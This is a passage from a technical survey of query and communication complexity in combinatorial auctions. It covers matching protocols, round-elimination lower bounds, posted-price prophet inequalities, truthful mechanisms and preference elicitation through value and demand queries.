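The auctioneer then makes up the shortfall one bidder at a time. It looks for a chain in which a bidder without a good takes one from a second bidder, who takes one from a third, and so on until someone takes a free good. Finding a chain takes on the order of n queries, because each query either brings a new bidder into the search or rules one out. For a million bidders, the total is on the order of a billion queries, compared with a trillion for asking about every bidder-good pair.

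The only known lower bound is of order n, and Nisan shows that order n queries are enough to verify that a given matching is the best. If messages of any kind are allowed, about n bits are enough to find the best matching, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mehra and colleagues note that no known method using demand queries comes close to this. Nisan also left open whether a randomized protocol can find an exact matching in few rounds.

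### Value queries without extra rounds

With a value query in this market, the auctioneer asks whether a bundle contains at least one acceptable good. The auctioneer can find the first acceptable good in a ranking by asking about the top half, then repeatedly halving the part that must contain it. For a million goods, this takes about 20 value queries. Each query depends on the previous answer, so replacing each round of demand queries takes about 20 rounds of value queries.

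Mehra and colleagues avoid the extra rounds for the random protocol, which only needs each bidder to name a random acceptable good. The auctioneer numbers the goods in binary and draws a random sample, hoping that exactly one good in it is acceptable to the bidder. For each binary digit, the auctioneer sends one value query about the sampled goods with a 0 in that position and another about those with a 1. If the sample contains exactly one acceptable good, exactly one query in each pair gets a positive answer, and these answers give the good's number.

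The auctioneer doesn't know how long the bidder's list is, so it tries about 20 sampling rates, each half of the one before. It asks each bidder roughly 800 value queries, times a small number of repetitions, all in the same round.

### Bundles in a single round

Dobzinski and colleagues study one-round protocols in which subadditive bidders for bundles of m goods each send a message of polynomial length. They find a protocol that approximates the optimal welfare to within a factor of about m^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. This improves on the natural approach of having each bidder send a compressed version of its valuation, because any such summary can misstate values by a factor of order √m.

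The protocol is easiest to explain in a simplified market where a good adds either $1 or nothing to the value of a bundle, and where some near-optimal allocation gives exactly t goods to each bidder who receives any. Each bidder reports non-overlapping bundles that contain t/2 goods and are worth t/2 dollars, until it can't find another. The reported bundles must include at least half of the goods the bidder would get in that allocation, since otherwise the bidder could form another bundle from the missing ones. But these goods may be scattered across many reported bundles.

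The auctioneer chooses the best allocation according to the reports. If the allocation serves s bidders, and each of them reports about l bundles, the auctioneer can do at least as well as each of these methods:

- Give each of the s bidders one good from its share of the near-optimal allocation. This loses a factor of about t.
- Give each bidder the largest part of its share that lies within a single reported bundle. This loses a factor of about l.
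- Let each bidder draw one of its reported bundles at random, and settle conflicts by lottery. About s/l bidders compete for each good, so this loses a factor of about s/l.

The product of the three factors is t · s, which is at most m because s bidders receive t goods each. At least one factor is therefore no larger than about m^(1/3). But extending the protocol from the simplified market to all subadditive valuations worsens the guarantee by another factor of order log³ m. For a million goods, log³ m is about 8,000 and m^(1/3) is 100, so the guarantee is informative only for far larger markets.

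Dobzinski and colleagues also prove that no one-round protocol with messages of polynomial length achieves a factor of m^(1/4−ε). A small version of their hard market has 1,000 bidders and 11,000 goods, of which 1,000 are central goods that interest every bidder. Each bidder is also interested in 100 of the other goods, chosen at random. The bidder has a long list of ten-good bundles, and values any set of goods at the largest number of goods it shares with any one listed bundle. One special bundle contains no central goods. The others are drawn at random from the bidder's 1,100 goods, so each contains only about one non-central good.

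If each bidder gets as much as possible of its special bundle, welfare is about 6,300. Without the special bundles, it is about 2,000, because most of the value comes from the 1,000 central goods. A bidder can't tell which of its bundles is special because it doesn't know which goods are central, and its list of bundles is too long to report. In larger versions of this market, the loss grows almost as fast as m^(1/4).

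This market is hard because the bidders' valuations are related through the central goods. When valuations are instead drawn independently from known distributions, bidders can submit one bid per good in a single round, and giving each good to its highest bidder secures at least half of the best expected welfare. Dobzinski and colleagues cite this result from Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier.

Even for gross substitutes valuations, finding an optimal allocation in one round takes exponential communication, but polynomial communication is enough with more rounds. The best approximation factor achievable in one round is unknown for both gross substitutes and submodular valuations.

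With r rounds, Dobzinski and colleagues achieve an approximation factor of about r · m^(1/(r+1)) for subadditive bidders, ignoring logarithms. In each round, every bidder without goods reports non-overlapping bundles made up of goods it reported before that are still free. The auctioneer gives a bidder the free part of a reported bundle if that part is at least a fraction m^(−1/(r+1)) of the bundle. As in the matching protocol, if a bidder gets nothing, other bidders must have taken nearly everything on its list. With about log m rounds, the factor falls to a fixed power of log m.

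### Removing one round at a time

*Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) shows that this trade-off is nearly optimal. With polynomial communication, r rounds cannot achieve an approximation factor better than about m^(1/(2r+1))/r, even for XOS bidders. A constant factor therefore requires at least on the order of log m/log log m rounds.

The proof uses round elimination, a technique that Alon and colleagues had adapted to markets with many bidders. It starts with a market that is hard for one round, similar to the one with central goods, and uses that market to build one that is hard for two rounds.

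In the two-round market, the bidders are divided into groups. Each bidder's valuation combines its roles in a huge number of one-round markets, each with its own set of goods. Only one of a group's markets is real, meaning that the members' valuations fit together as in the hard one-round market. The others are decoys, in which each member's role is drawn independently. The real markets of different groups have no goods in common, while the decoys mostly use a small pool of goods that all groups share. Most of the potential welfare is therefore in the real markets, but a bidder who sees only its own valuation can't tell which of its markets is real.

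Suppose a bidder has roles in p markets and sends b bits in the first round. Since the bidder doesn't know which market is real, its message reveals on average at most b/p bits about its role there, which is almost nothing because p is exponential and b is only polynomial. At best, the first round shows the group which market is real, leaving one round for a market that is hard to solve in one round.

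To make this rigorous, Assadi supposes that a good two-round protocol exists and uses it to build a good one-round protocol. The bidders in a one-round market treat it as the real part of a two-round market. They jointly draw a random set of first-round messages, and each bidder privately makes up decoys consistent with them. They can then start the two-round protocol at its second round. This would solve the one-round market in one round, which is impossible, so the two-round protocol cannot exist. Repeating the construction gives markets that are hard for three rounds, four rounds and so on.

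The sizes of these markets explain the formula. The one-round market has about k³ goods and a loss of about k, where k sets the market's scale. Each added round multiplies the number of goods by about k² but leaves the loss at about k/r. With r rounds, the number of goods m is about k^(2r+1), so k is about m^(1/(2r+1)). Alon and colleagues use smaller markets that do not overlap inside a larger one, and each added round raises the number of bidders to the fifth power. Assadi lets the smaller markets overlap slightly, so exponentially many fit into a market that is only polynomially larger.

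The theorem itself is about estimating the highest possible welfare. It also limits protocols that find an allocation, because one extra round lets the bidders report what their bundles are worth. For a single round, the best possible factor for estimating welfare is about m^(1/3). The best factor for finding an allocation is between m^(1/4) and m^(1/3), and Assadi considers it plausible that m^(1/4) is achievable.

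All these limits apply when the bidders in a round answer at the same time. Approaching n bidders one after another, as with sequential posted prices, counts as n rounds, even if each bidder answers only once.

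## What can one demand query per bidder achieve?

In a posted-price mechanism, the auctioneer sets a price for every good and then approaches the bidders one at a time. Each bidder buys the bundle of unsold goods it likes best at the posted prices. This takes one demand query per bidder, however many goods there are.

### Why bidders answer truthfully

A bidder's answer determines which of the available bundles the bidder gets, but doesn't affect the prices it faces or the goods that remain when its turn comes. Its best answer is therefore the bundle with the largest surplus. In an auction that queries the same bidder repeatedly, a bidder might name fewer goods early on to keep later prices low.

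Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, point out that even a group of bidders cannot make every member better off by coordinating false answers. Bidders also don't need to know how the auctioneer chose the prices.

### Half price for one good

The prices are hard to choose. If they are too low, early bidders take goods that later ones value far more, and if they are too high, goods go unsold. If the auctioneer knows the distribution of each bidder's valuation and the valuations are independent, pricing a single good at half the expected highest value guarantees at least half of the best expected welfare.

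For example, Ana and Ben each value a camera at $2 or $10 with equal probability. The higher of the two values is $10 three times out of four and $2 otherwise, so the benchmark averages $8, and the auctioneer sets a price of $4. Welfare is the sum of two parts:

- **Revenue.** The camera sells with probability 3/4, for an average of $3.
- **Surplus.** The camera stays unsold with probability 1/4, so each bidder finds it available at least that often. Its availability depends only on earlier bidders, not on the bidder's own value. If both bidders always found it available, their surpluses would add up to at least $8 − $4 = $4 on average. They therefore get at least a quarter of that, or $1.

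The total is at least $4, half of the benchmark. A different probability of sale would give the same total, because the surplus part gains whatever the revenue part loses. Prices with this property are called balanced. The actual welfare is higher, at $7.50, because the camera always goes to a bidder who values it at $10 if there is one.

No pricing rule can guarantee more than half the benchmark. Suppose Ana comes first and always values the camera at $1, while Ben values it at $100 with probability 1/100 and at $0 otherwise. The benchmark is $1.99. At a price below $1, Ana buys the camera, so welfare is $1. At a higher price, only Ben might buy it, so average welfare is at most $1. Such guarantees are called prophet inequalities because the benchmark is what a prophet who foresaw every valuation could achieve.

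### Many goods

Feldman and colleagues extend the rule to XOS bidders. When the best allocation gives an XOS bidder a bundle, one of the additive valuations that make up the bidder's valuation splits the bundle's value into a contribution from each good. In the earlier spare-room example, a bidder who gets the desk and the chair values the pair at $4, and each good contributes $2. The contributions of all the goods add up to the benchmark. The auctioneer prices each good at half its expected contribution.

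The expected revenue from a good is its price times the probability that it sells. To bound the surplus, imagine that each arriving bidder draws new valuations for all the other bidders, finds the best allocation for that imaginary market, and considers the bundle it would receive. Some of those goods may already be sold, but the bidder could buy the remaining ones whose contributions to the bundle's value exceed their prices. Because the bidder's valuation is XOS, the goods it buys are worth at least the sum of their contributions.

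The imaginary market is independent of what earlier bidders bought, so the surplus from each good is at least the probability that it stays unsold times the difference between its expected contribution and its price. The price is half of the expected contribution, so this difference equals the price, and revenue and surplus from the good again add up to at least its price. Summing over all goods gives at least half of the benchmark. This holds for any order of arrival, even if an adversary picks each bidder after seeing what the previous ones bought.

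The rule fails when bidders need many goods together. Suppose Ben comes first and would pay $1 for any one of ten goods, while Ana would pay $9.90 for all ten and nothing for fewer. If any good costs less than $1, Ben buys one and Ana can no longer get all ten. If every good costs at least $1, all ten cost at least $10 and Ana buys nothing. Welfare is therefore at most $1 out of a possible $9.90, even if the auctioneer knows both valuations exactly. For valuations built from packages of at most k complementary goods, Feldman and colleagues guarantee 1/(4k) of the optimal welfare, apart from a small sampling error, and show that losing a factor proportional to k is unavoidable.

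### Estimating the prices from samples

In practice, the auctioneer may have only sample valuations, such as those from similar past markets. Feldman and colleagues estimate each good's expected contribution by averaging over the samples. With 100 goods and 100 bidders, their formula requires roughly 370,000 samples per good to keep the welfare loss from estimation errors below the largest value a single bidder can have.

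Averages are hard to estimate because they can depend on rare, very high values. In the example with Ben's $100, an auctioneer with 50 samples has a 60 percent chance of never seeing that value. A price at which the good sells exactly half the time is easier to find and works just as well. If B is the benchmark and p is such a price, the revenue is p/2 and the surplus is at least (B − p)/2, so their sum is at least B/2 for any p.

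With many goods, each good's chance of selling also depends on the prices of the others. Dütting and colleagues proved in 2024 that there are prices at which every good sells roughly half the time, and that polynomially many samples are enough for a truthful mechanism with a factor of 2 + ε. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, reduce the number of samples to order log log m for m goods and a fixed ε. They draw the prices at random and require only that goods do not sell too often at low prices while selling too rarely at high prices.

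The auctioneer learns the prices by simulating sales to the sampled bidders and adjusting the price distribution for each good after each simulation. This takes many demand queries to the sampled valuations, but each real bidder still answers only one.

### Subadditive bidders

For subadditive bidders, a good's contribution is harder to define. In the earlier example, three goods are worth $2 together but $1 in pairs. If each good is assigned an amount so that no pair's total exceeds $1, the three amounts add up to at most $1.50. With m goods, the shortfall can reach a factor of order log m, so the half-price rule guarantees only a factor of that order.

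Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier (2020), in *An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, improve the factor to order log log m, still with one fixed price per good. In their proof, the bidder tries to buy a random part of its bundle from the best allocation, rather than the whole bundle. The prices ensure that this part leaves the bidder enough surplus whichever goods are already gone.

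Other methods achieve a constant factor without item prices. Correa and Cristi proved in 2023 that a factor of 6 is possible, but gave no efficient way to achieve it. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (MacRury, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves 6 + ε with polynomially many demand queries. The algorithm observes each arriving bidder's valuation, draws a tentative bundle from a linear program like the one in Feige's method, and gives the bidder the available goods on which the bidder's score exceeds a threshold.

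*Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026) cites a general method for turning any such algorithm into posted prices, but these prices can be for bundles and can differ between bidders. MacRury and colleagues list achieving a constant factor with item prices as an open problem.

### A single sample from each distribution

In November 2026, Chawla and Dang, in *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations*, showed that one sample from each bidder's distribution is enough to secure 1/120 of the best expected welfare for subadditive bidders. The method is easiest to explain with three samples per bidder:

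1. When a bidder arrives, the auctioneer combines its valuation with sampled valuations for all the others, taken at random from the first two samples. The bidder's share of the best allocation in this made-up market becomes its tentative bundle.
2. The auctioneer draws a random score for each good in the bundle.
3. The auctioneer has already put the bidders in the third sample through the same two steps. The arriving bidder gets every unsold good in its tentative bundle on which its score beats all of theirs.

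The scores must protect the bidder against any rival scores. Suppose two sets of scores for the same bundle come from the same distribution. The goods won by the first set and the goods won by the second together make up the bundle, so by subadditivity each part is worth at least half the bundle on average. A standard theorem about two-player games then gives a single distribution of scores that does almost this well against every rival, after an adjustment for the size of the scores.

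This gives 1/30 of the benchmark with three samples, and a general reduction to one sample lowers the share by another factor of 4, to 1/120. If the auctioneer uses Feige's efficient method in step 1 instead of finding the best allocation, the final share is 1/240.

The result reduces the number of samples needed, but not the number of queries. It assumes that the auctioneer sees each arriving bidder's whole valuation. Computing the scores from value and demand queries instead can take exponentially many queries. Chawla and Dang's paper gives this lower bound for any procedure whose scores guarantee a fixed share of the bundle's value against every rival. The AI model GPT-6.2 Astra proposed the scores and proved the lower bound.

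The proof compares a simple valuation, which depends only on the number of goods, with a version that has random discounts. The discounts have an exponentially small chance of changing any given bundle's value, and they never raise it. So if the bundle a bidder would demand under the simple valuation keeps its value, it is still the best choice, and a demand query is as unlikely to reveal the discounts as a value query. The rival scores are high on the goods with small discounts, so if the queries don't reveal the discounts, the procedure mostly obtains goods that are worth little.

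The lower bound does not rule out another single-sample method that needs few queries. For XOS bidders, Rubinstein and Singla give a truthful method of this kind that uses posted prices, but its approximation factor is of order log log m.

### Starting without any knowledge

If the auctioneer knows nothing about the valuations, it has to learn good prices from the bidders without giving them a reason to lie. Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) do this with a binary search in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*. Suppose for now that the auctioneer knows roughly the highest value any bidder has for all the goods together. It can then limit each good's price to a short list of candidates, each twice the one before, plus zero. With a million goods, the list for each good has only 64 candidates.

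The mechanism works as follows:

1. Assign each bidder to a group at random. With 64 candidates, there are seven groups.
2. Choose one group at random, without telling the bidders, to be the one that really receives goods.
3. Price every good at the middle of its candidate list and let the members of the first group buy in turn, starting with all goods available.
4. For each good that sold, keep the upper half of its candidates. For each good that did not, keep the lower half.
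5. Repeat with the next group until each good has a single price left, and use these prices for the last group.

With eight candidates, the search for one good's price might go like this:

| Group | Candidates | Price | Sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | $0, $1, $2, $4, $8, $16, $32, $64 | $8 | yes |
| second | $8, $16, $32, $64 | $32 | no |
| third | $8, $16 | $16 | yes |
| fourth | $16 | $16 | final price |

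Only one group's purchases are carried out. Each bidder belongs to only one group, so its answer can affect other bidders' prices but never its own. If its group's purchases are the ones carried out, the bidder gets exactly what it named, so a truthful answer is always its best choice.

The search can settle on a wrong price, but the proof shows that errors along the way tend to come with welfare in some group. Suppose the best allocation gives a good to Ana, and its right price is $16. If the good sells for more than $16 in some group, that group's sale brings in enough revenue. If it goes unsold at $16 or less, Ana could have bought it at that price had she been in that group. If neither happens, the search ends at the right price.

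The mechanism benefits from any of these cases only if Ana is in a particular group and a particular group is the real one. With g groups, both happen with probability 1/g². Since g is of order log log m, the approximation factor for XOS bidders is of order (log log m)². For subadditive bidders, even the right prices lose another factor of log log m, so the approximation factor is of order (log log m)³.

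The auctioneer still needs the highest value any bidder has for all the goods together. It puts about half the bidders in a pool and asks each of them a single value query, for all the goods together. With probability one half, it sells everything to the highest bidder in the pool at the second-highest reported value, so bidders in the pool have no reason to lie. Otherwise, the pool gets nothing, and the auctioneer uses the highest report to set the candidate prices for the other half. Every bidder answers only one query, either a value query or a demand query.

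### Two decades of smaller factors

The first truthful mechanism with polynomially many queries, by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, had a factor of order √m. Assadi and Singla (2019) explain in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* that earlier randomized mechanisms learned only rough facts about the prices and guessed the rest, while theirs learned a separate price for most goods. The table lists each mechanism's factor for XOS bidders and its value for a million goods, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants.

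| Year | Factor | At a million goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | log² m | 397 |
| 2007 | log m · log log m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √(log m) | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 80 |
| 2020 | (log log m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | log log m | 4.3 |

The progress after 2016 is mostly theoretical. Ignoring constants, (log log m)² falls below √(log m) only when the number of goods exceeds 2^65,536. With seven groups, the proof of Assadi and colleagues gives a factor of at least 784 for a million goods, so it improves on the crude factor-n guarantee only when there are more than 784 bidders. These are worst-case guarantees, and the mechanism may do much better in ordinary markets.

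Rubinstein and Singla's 2026 mechanism also learns from some groups and sells to another, but the real sale does not have to happen in one particular group. It sells at prices drawn from those it learned, and loses only the factor that comes from serving a single group, which contains about 1/log log m of the bidders. The improvement requires more queries, because the auctioneer has to work out the prices at which the training bidders would have bought each good. Each training bidder answers many demand queries and receives nothing.

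In October 2026, MacRury and colleagues still cited (log log m)³ as the best factor for a truthful mechanism with subadditive bidders. Even for submodular bidders, it is not known whether a truthful mechanism can achieve a constant factor without knowing the distributions.

### One query each, but one bidder at a time

Posted prices use fewer queries but more rounds, because each bidder has to know which items the earlier bidders left. The binary search has only a few groups, but the bidders within each group also buy in turn. With a million bidders, posted prices take a million queries and up to a million rounds. The random protocol for the matching market takes up to five million queries but can finish in five rounds, with a similar guarantee, ignoring constants.

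Asking all bidders at once at the same prices would work less well, because several may ask for the same good. Feldman and colleagues cite a proof that if all bidders must simultaneously get a bundle they most prefer, the welfare loss for XOS bidders can grow linearly with market size, even when the auctioneer knows every valuation.

The delay depends on how long bidders need to answer. If each of 100 companies takes a day to find its best bundle, the sale takes 100 days. When the distributions are known, the auctioneer can announce the prices at the start, so companies can do much of the work in advance and then only need to check which goods are left. With the binary search, bidders in later groups cannot prepare this way, because their prices depend on what earlier groups buy.

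## Can preferences with a short description be learned from few queries?

The exponential lower bounds rely on valuations that take exponentially long to write down. In the mirror-image markets, a bidder's value for one half of the goods reveals nothing about its value for any other half. Real preferences may be simpler. For example, a mobile operator that wants any one of five regional packages could just list the five with a value for each. The lower bounds don't rule out an auction that handles such bidders quickly, if the auctioneer can learn the short description through queries.

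Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, object to asking bidders for the description itself because people cannot state a formula that captures their preferences, although they can say what a given bundle is worth. Lahaie and Parkes add that queries spare bidders the work of translating their preferences into a format the auctioneer chooses.

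### Value queries, demand queries and learning theory

Computational learning theory studies a similar problem. In a model Dana Angluin introduced in 1987, a learner has to identify an unknown function exactly, using two types of query. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and is told the function's value there. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a function and is either told that it is correct or given a counterexample, an input on which it is wrong. When the unknown function is a valuation over bundles, a membership query is a value query.

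Equivalence queries are less natural in an auction because a bidder would have to check a complete model of its own valuation. Lahaie and Parkes use demand queries instead. The auctioneer chooses prices at which its model predicts that the bidder will want a certain bundle S, and asks whether the bidder does. If the bidder prefers another bundle T, the model must be wrong about the value of S or T, because it predicts at least as much surplus from S as from T. Value queries for the two bundles then reveal the error.

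A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is right about other bundles. But the auctioneer needs only the best allocation, so Lahaie and Parkes run a learning algorithm for each bidder and link them as follows:

1. Compute the allocation that would be best if every model were correct, and bundle prices that support it under the models.
2. Propose to each bidder its bundle at these prices. The bidder either accepts or names a bundle it likes better.
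3. If every bidder accepts, stop.
4. Otherwise, use value queries to find the error in each contradicted model, repair the model, and return to step 1.

When every bidder accepts, the allocation is efficient even if some models are still wrong. Each bidder has confirmed that no other bundle would give it a larger surplus, and the seller's revenue depends only on the prices. The accepted prices are the supporting prices that any proof of efficiency must reveal.

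### A bidder who wants either of two bundles

Suppose the goods are a camera body, a lens, a tripod and a flash. Ana would pay $10 for the body and lens, $8 for the tripod and flash, but only $10 for all four. Ben would pay $6 for the lens and doesn't care about the rest. The best allocation gives Ana the tripod and flash and Ben the lens, for a total welfare of $14.

The auctioneer models each bidder as a list of bundles with values. Both lists start out empty, so it proposes giving each bidder nothing, at prices of zero. Ben names the lens, and one value query shows that it is worth $6 to him. Ana names the body, lens and tripod, which she values at $10. To find out which of these goods matter, the auctioneer removes them one at a time. Her value drops to zero without the body or without the lens, but stays at $10 without the tripod. The auctioneer adds the body and lens to her list as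 one bundle.

| Proposal | To Ana | To Ben | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | nothing; every bundle is free | nothing; every bundle is free | prefers body, lens, tripod | prefers lens |
| second | body and lens for $6 | nothing; the lens costs $6 | prefers tripod and flash, which are free | accepts |
| third | tripod and flash for free; body and lens cost $2 | lens for $2 | accepts | accepts |

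Using the models after the first repair, the auctioneer proposes giving Ana the body and lens for $6. This would leave her a surplus of $4, but she prefers the tripod and flash, which are free and would give her a surplus of $8. The model of her preferences values them at zero, so the auctioneer has found a second error. Three value queries show that she values the tripod and flash at $8, but only if she gets both. Both bidders accept the third proposal. The auction has taken six demand queries and eight value queries, while full reports would have contained thirty values.

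If the tripod and flash had been worth only $3 to Ana, she would have accepted the second proposal, and the auctioneer would never have learned that she valued them. The auctioneer would not have needed to know, because the best allocation would have given her the body and lens. Even then, at a price of $10, which also supports the allocation under the models, the body and lens would have left her no surplus, and she would have named the tripod and flash instead. Lahaie and Parkes conjecture that the lowest supporting prices generally make bidders reveal the least.

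For a bidder with t bundles on its list and m goods, the learning algorithm needs t + 1 equivalence queries and at most tm value queries. In the auction, every failed proposal adds a correct bundle to at least one list, so the number of proposals is at most one more than the total number of bundles on the lists. With twenty goods and ten bidders who have ten bundles each, there would be at most 101 proposals. Adding a bundle takes up to 22 value queries, two to find the error and twenty to remove unneeded goods, for a total of at most 2,200. Full reports from all ten bidders would contain more than ten million values. However, the method takes many rounds because each query about removing a good depends on the answer to the previous one.

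### Choosing a language

The bound depends on the length of the description, so it does not contradict Nisan and Segal. Bidders from the mirror-image markets would have lists of exponential length. Any format that can express every valuation needs very long descriptions for most of them. The hope is that bidders' actual valuations are among the exceptions.

A preference can be short in one format and long in another. For example, a bidder might want any ten goods out of a particular twenty in a market of 100. A list of acceptable bundles would have 184,756 entries, but the rule fits in one sentence. Lahaie and Parkes apply an existing algorithm for learning such rules. In this example, it needs at most about 13,800 demand queries and no value queries. The auctioneer has to know in advance that the bidder wants ten goods, but not which twenty they can come from.

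The query bound is higher for polynomials, which suit nearly additive valuations. For an additive bidder and twenty goods, the bound is 92,230 value queries, although twenty would be enough if the auctioneer knew the valuation was additive. Choosing a format that fits the bidder can therefore matter far more than choosing good queries within that format.

In *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*, Lahaie (2007) turns this into a design principle by giving each bidder a separate, replaceable learning algorithm. He notes that the iterative auctions with guaranteed efficiency had all represented preferences as lists of bundles. In his experiments, other formats needed fewer queries and converged faster where lists were a poor fit. Later designs replaced these exact learning algorithms with neural networks.

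### What value queries can learn alone

Without demand queries, preferences with a short description can still take many queries to learn. Blum and colleagues retell Angluin's example using pairs of shoes. Suppose there are twenty pairs, sold as forty separate shoes, and a buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a pair. The buyer will also pay $1 for one odd set, which contains one randomly chosen shoe from each pair. A list of only 21 bundles describes these preferences. But a value query reveals something new only if it is for exactly the odd set, and finding that set takes about 524,000 value queries on average. The learning algorithm for lists, which also uses equivalence queries, needs 22 of them and at most 840 value queries.

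Each shoe in the odd set appears in the description twice, in that set and in its pair. Zinkevich and colleagues show that value queries are enough to learn a large class of valuations in which every good appears only once. Each valuation is a tree in which every good has a value and each branching point either adds the values below it, takes the largest of them, or adds them only if none is zero. For example, a traveler who wants one vacation takes the best destination, and each destination requires both a flight and a hotel.

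If the tree contains only sums and maximums, the auctioneer can reconstruct it from the values of single goods and pairs. In the earlier spare-room example, the desk and the chair are worth $2 each and the treadmill $3. The desk and chair together are worth $4, so their values add up. The treadmill with either of them is worth only $3, so it is an alternative to both. The tree therefore takes the maximum of the treadmill's value and the sum of the desk's and chair's values, which correctly gives $4 for all three goods. With twenty goods, this method takes 210 value queries.

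Goods that are worthless alone make the problem harder, because a single good or a pair with zero value may still be part of a valuable combination. Zinkevich and colleagues first use a known algorithm to find which combinations have any value, then determine which branching points are sums and which are maximums. Together, these steps still take on the order of m² queries for m goods. For trees with only sums and maximums, they also allow for small deviations. If every true value is within $1 of the value given by such a tree, the reconstructed tree is off by less than $61 for any bundle of ten goods.

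Their other class, Toolbox DNF, describes a bidder with a set of tasks that each require certain goods. The value of a bundle is the total value of the tasks it makes possible. Suppose a company can make one drug, worth $5 million, with patents A and B, and another, worth $3 million, with patents B and C. It values all three patents at $8 million. If the auctioneer removes A, the value falls to $3 million, and removing B or C as well reduces it to zero, so B and C make up a task worth $3 million. The other $5 million must come from tasks not yet found, and the auctioneer repeats the search on that remainder until the tasks found account for the full $8 million.

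Here one value query can replace an equivalence query. All tasks have positive values, so if the model is missing any task, its value for all the goods together is too low. With twenty patents and ten drugs, the search takes about 200 value queries. The method would fail if some goods were substitutes, because a negative term could cancel out the value of a missing task.

*Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) adds further classes, including valuations in which goods interact only in groups of at most k. If goods interact only in pairs, the values of single goods and pairs determine the value of every bundle, so twenty goods again require 210 queries. With groups of up to ten, the same approach requires 616,665 queries.

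Santi and colleagues also prove that if two classes are each easy to learn, so is their union. The auctioneer can run both learning algorithms and, if they end with different models, ask the bidder for the value of a bundle on which the models disagree. The auctioneer therefore doesn't need to know in advance which of the classes the bidder belongs to.

Even then, computing the allocation may take too long. Zinkevich and colleagues show that guaranteeing more than half of the benchmark is NP-hard for two bidders whose tree-shaped valuations are fully known. For two bidders with tasks, a standard network-flow algorithm finds the best allocation quickly.

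### When finding the allocation is easier, and when learning is

The auctioneer can sometimes find the best allocation without coming close to learning the valuations. If it already knows one bidder's list of t bundles, t + 1 value queries to the other bidder are enough, however complicated that bidder's valuation is. The best allocation gives the first bidder either nothing or exactly one listed bundle, so the auctioneer only has to ask the other bidder what the remaining goods are worth in each of these t + 1 cases.

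Blum and colleagues find that learning bidders' valuations can take far more queries than finding the best allocation, even when both valuations are unknown and have short descriptions. In their example, each of two bidders accepts any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size. With twenty goods, identifying the secret bundle can take at least 167,960 value queries, but finding the best allocation takes about eight. The auctioneer first finds the size that one bidder requires, then finds two bundles of that size that the bidder accepts. It asks the other bidder about the goods left over from the first bundle. If the other bidder refuses them, the auctioneer gives the first bidder the second bundle instead. The new leftovers are acceptable if the refused ones were the other bidder's secret bundle. Otherwise, no allocation can satisfy both bidders.

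This advantage disappears for some classes. To check whether a model misses any bundle that a bidder accepts, the auctioneer can invent a second bidder whose valuation is the mirror image of the model and look for an allocation that satisfies both. Any such allocation gives the real bidder a bundle that it accepts and the model rejects. Blum and colleagues use this check to prove that, for many classes of bundle lists, a fast way to find allocations for the class and its mirror images would also yield a fast way to learn the lists.

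Approximate learning, by contrast, does not carry over to auctions. Learning theorists often accept a model that is right on nearly all random inputs, and Angluin showed that value queries and random examples are enough to learn a list of bundles this well. In the earlier grid market with 400 goods, each bidder accepts complete rows or columns and one set of about 200 goods chosen by coin tosses. A model of the row bidder that omits this set is wrong only about bundles that contain the whole set but no complete row. A random bundle has roughly a one in 2^200 chance of being one of these.

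Yet the best allocation under such models is worth $1, while the true optimum is $2. Finding the missing set takes more than 500,000 value queries on average. A model can therefore be almost perfect by the usual standard of prediction and still lead to an allocation with only half of the optimal welfare, if its one error concerns a bundle that the optimal allocation requires.

### Savings on random valuations

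The first experiments relied on much less structure. Hudson and Sandholm generated each bidder's valuation by going through the bundles in random order and drawing each value uniformly between the lowest and highest amounts that free disposal still allowed, up to $10 million. These valuations have complements and substitutes but generally no short description, so any reduction in queries had to come from free disposal and from ruling out allocations that could not be the best.

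Besides value queries, Hudson and Sandholm tried order queries, which ask which of two bundles a bidder prefers, and queries that ask a bidder to spend a little more effort tightening a bound on a value. They set the cost of an order query at one tenth that of a value query. Finding an exact value through bounds had a cost of 2, because the bidder had to work out both an upper and a lower bound. The table shows the average cost of finding an allocation and proving it optimal, over ten random markets with two bidders.

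| Queries | Goods | Average cost | Cost of full revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | 10 | 361 | 2,046 |
| value and order | 10 | 324 | 2,046 |
| bounds | 8 | 230 | 1,020 |
| bounds and order | 8 | 172 | 1,020 |

With value queries alone, the auctioneer asked for between 17 and 18 percent of all values when there were ten goods. The share fell steadily as the number of goods rose from two to ten. In markets with four goods, it stayed about constant or fell as the number of bidders rose from two to six. In an auction based on rank queries, the auctioneer also asked for a shrinking share as the number of goods rose, up to twelve. But this auction lost much of its advantage with more bidders, probably because their favorite bundles conflicted more often.

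The savings depended heavily on which values the auctioneer asked for. When it chose at random among all unknown values, it asked for nearly all of them. The 361 queries in the table were also chosen at random, but only among bundles that the bidder might still receive in an optimal allocation. A seemingly more sophisticated policy from Conen and Sandholm was to pick the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations. With that policy, the auctioneer asked for between half and all of the values, depending on how it broke ties.

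With value queries, the auctioneer almost always has to ask every bidder for their value for all the goods together, because free disposal puts no upper limit on that value. A demand query limits the values of all bundles at once, but the experiments did not include demand queries.

The markets were also small. The program stored every possible allocation, and two bidders and ten goods give 1,024 allocations, while twenty goods give over a million. Even when the share falls, a bidder may still have to answer many queries. With ten goods, each bidder had to value about 180 bundles on average. By comparison, a bidder with a list of five acceptable bundles would face at most 60 value queries under Lahaie and Parkes's method, plus the demand queries.

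## How do spectrum auctions ask bidders for their demand, and what do they miss?

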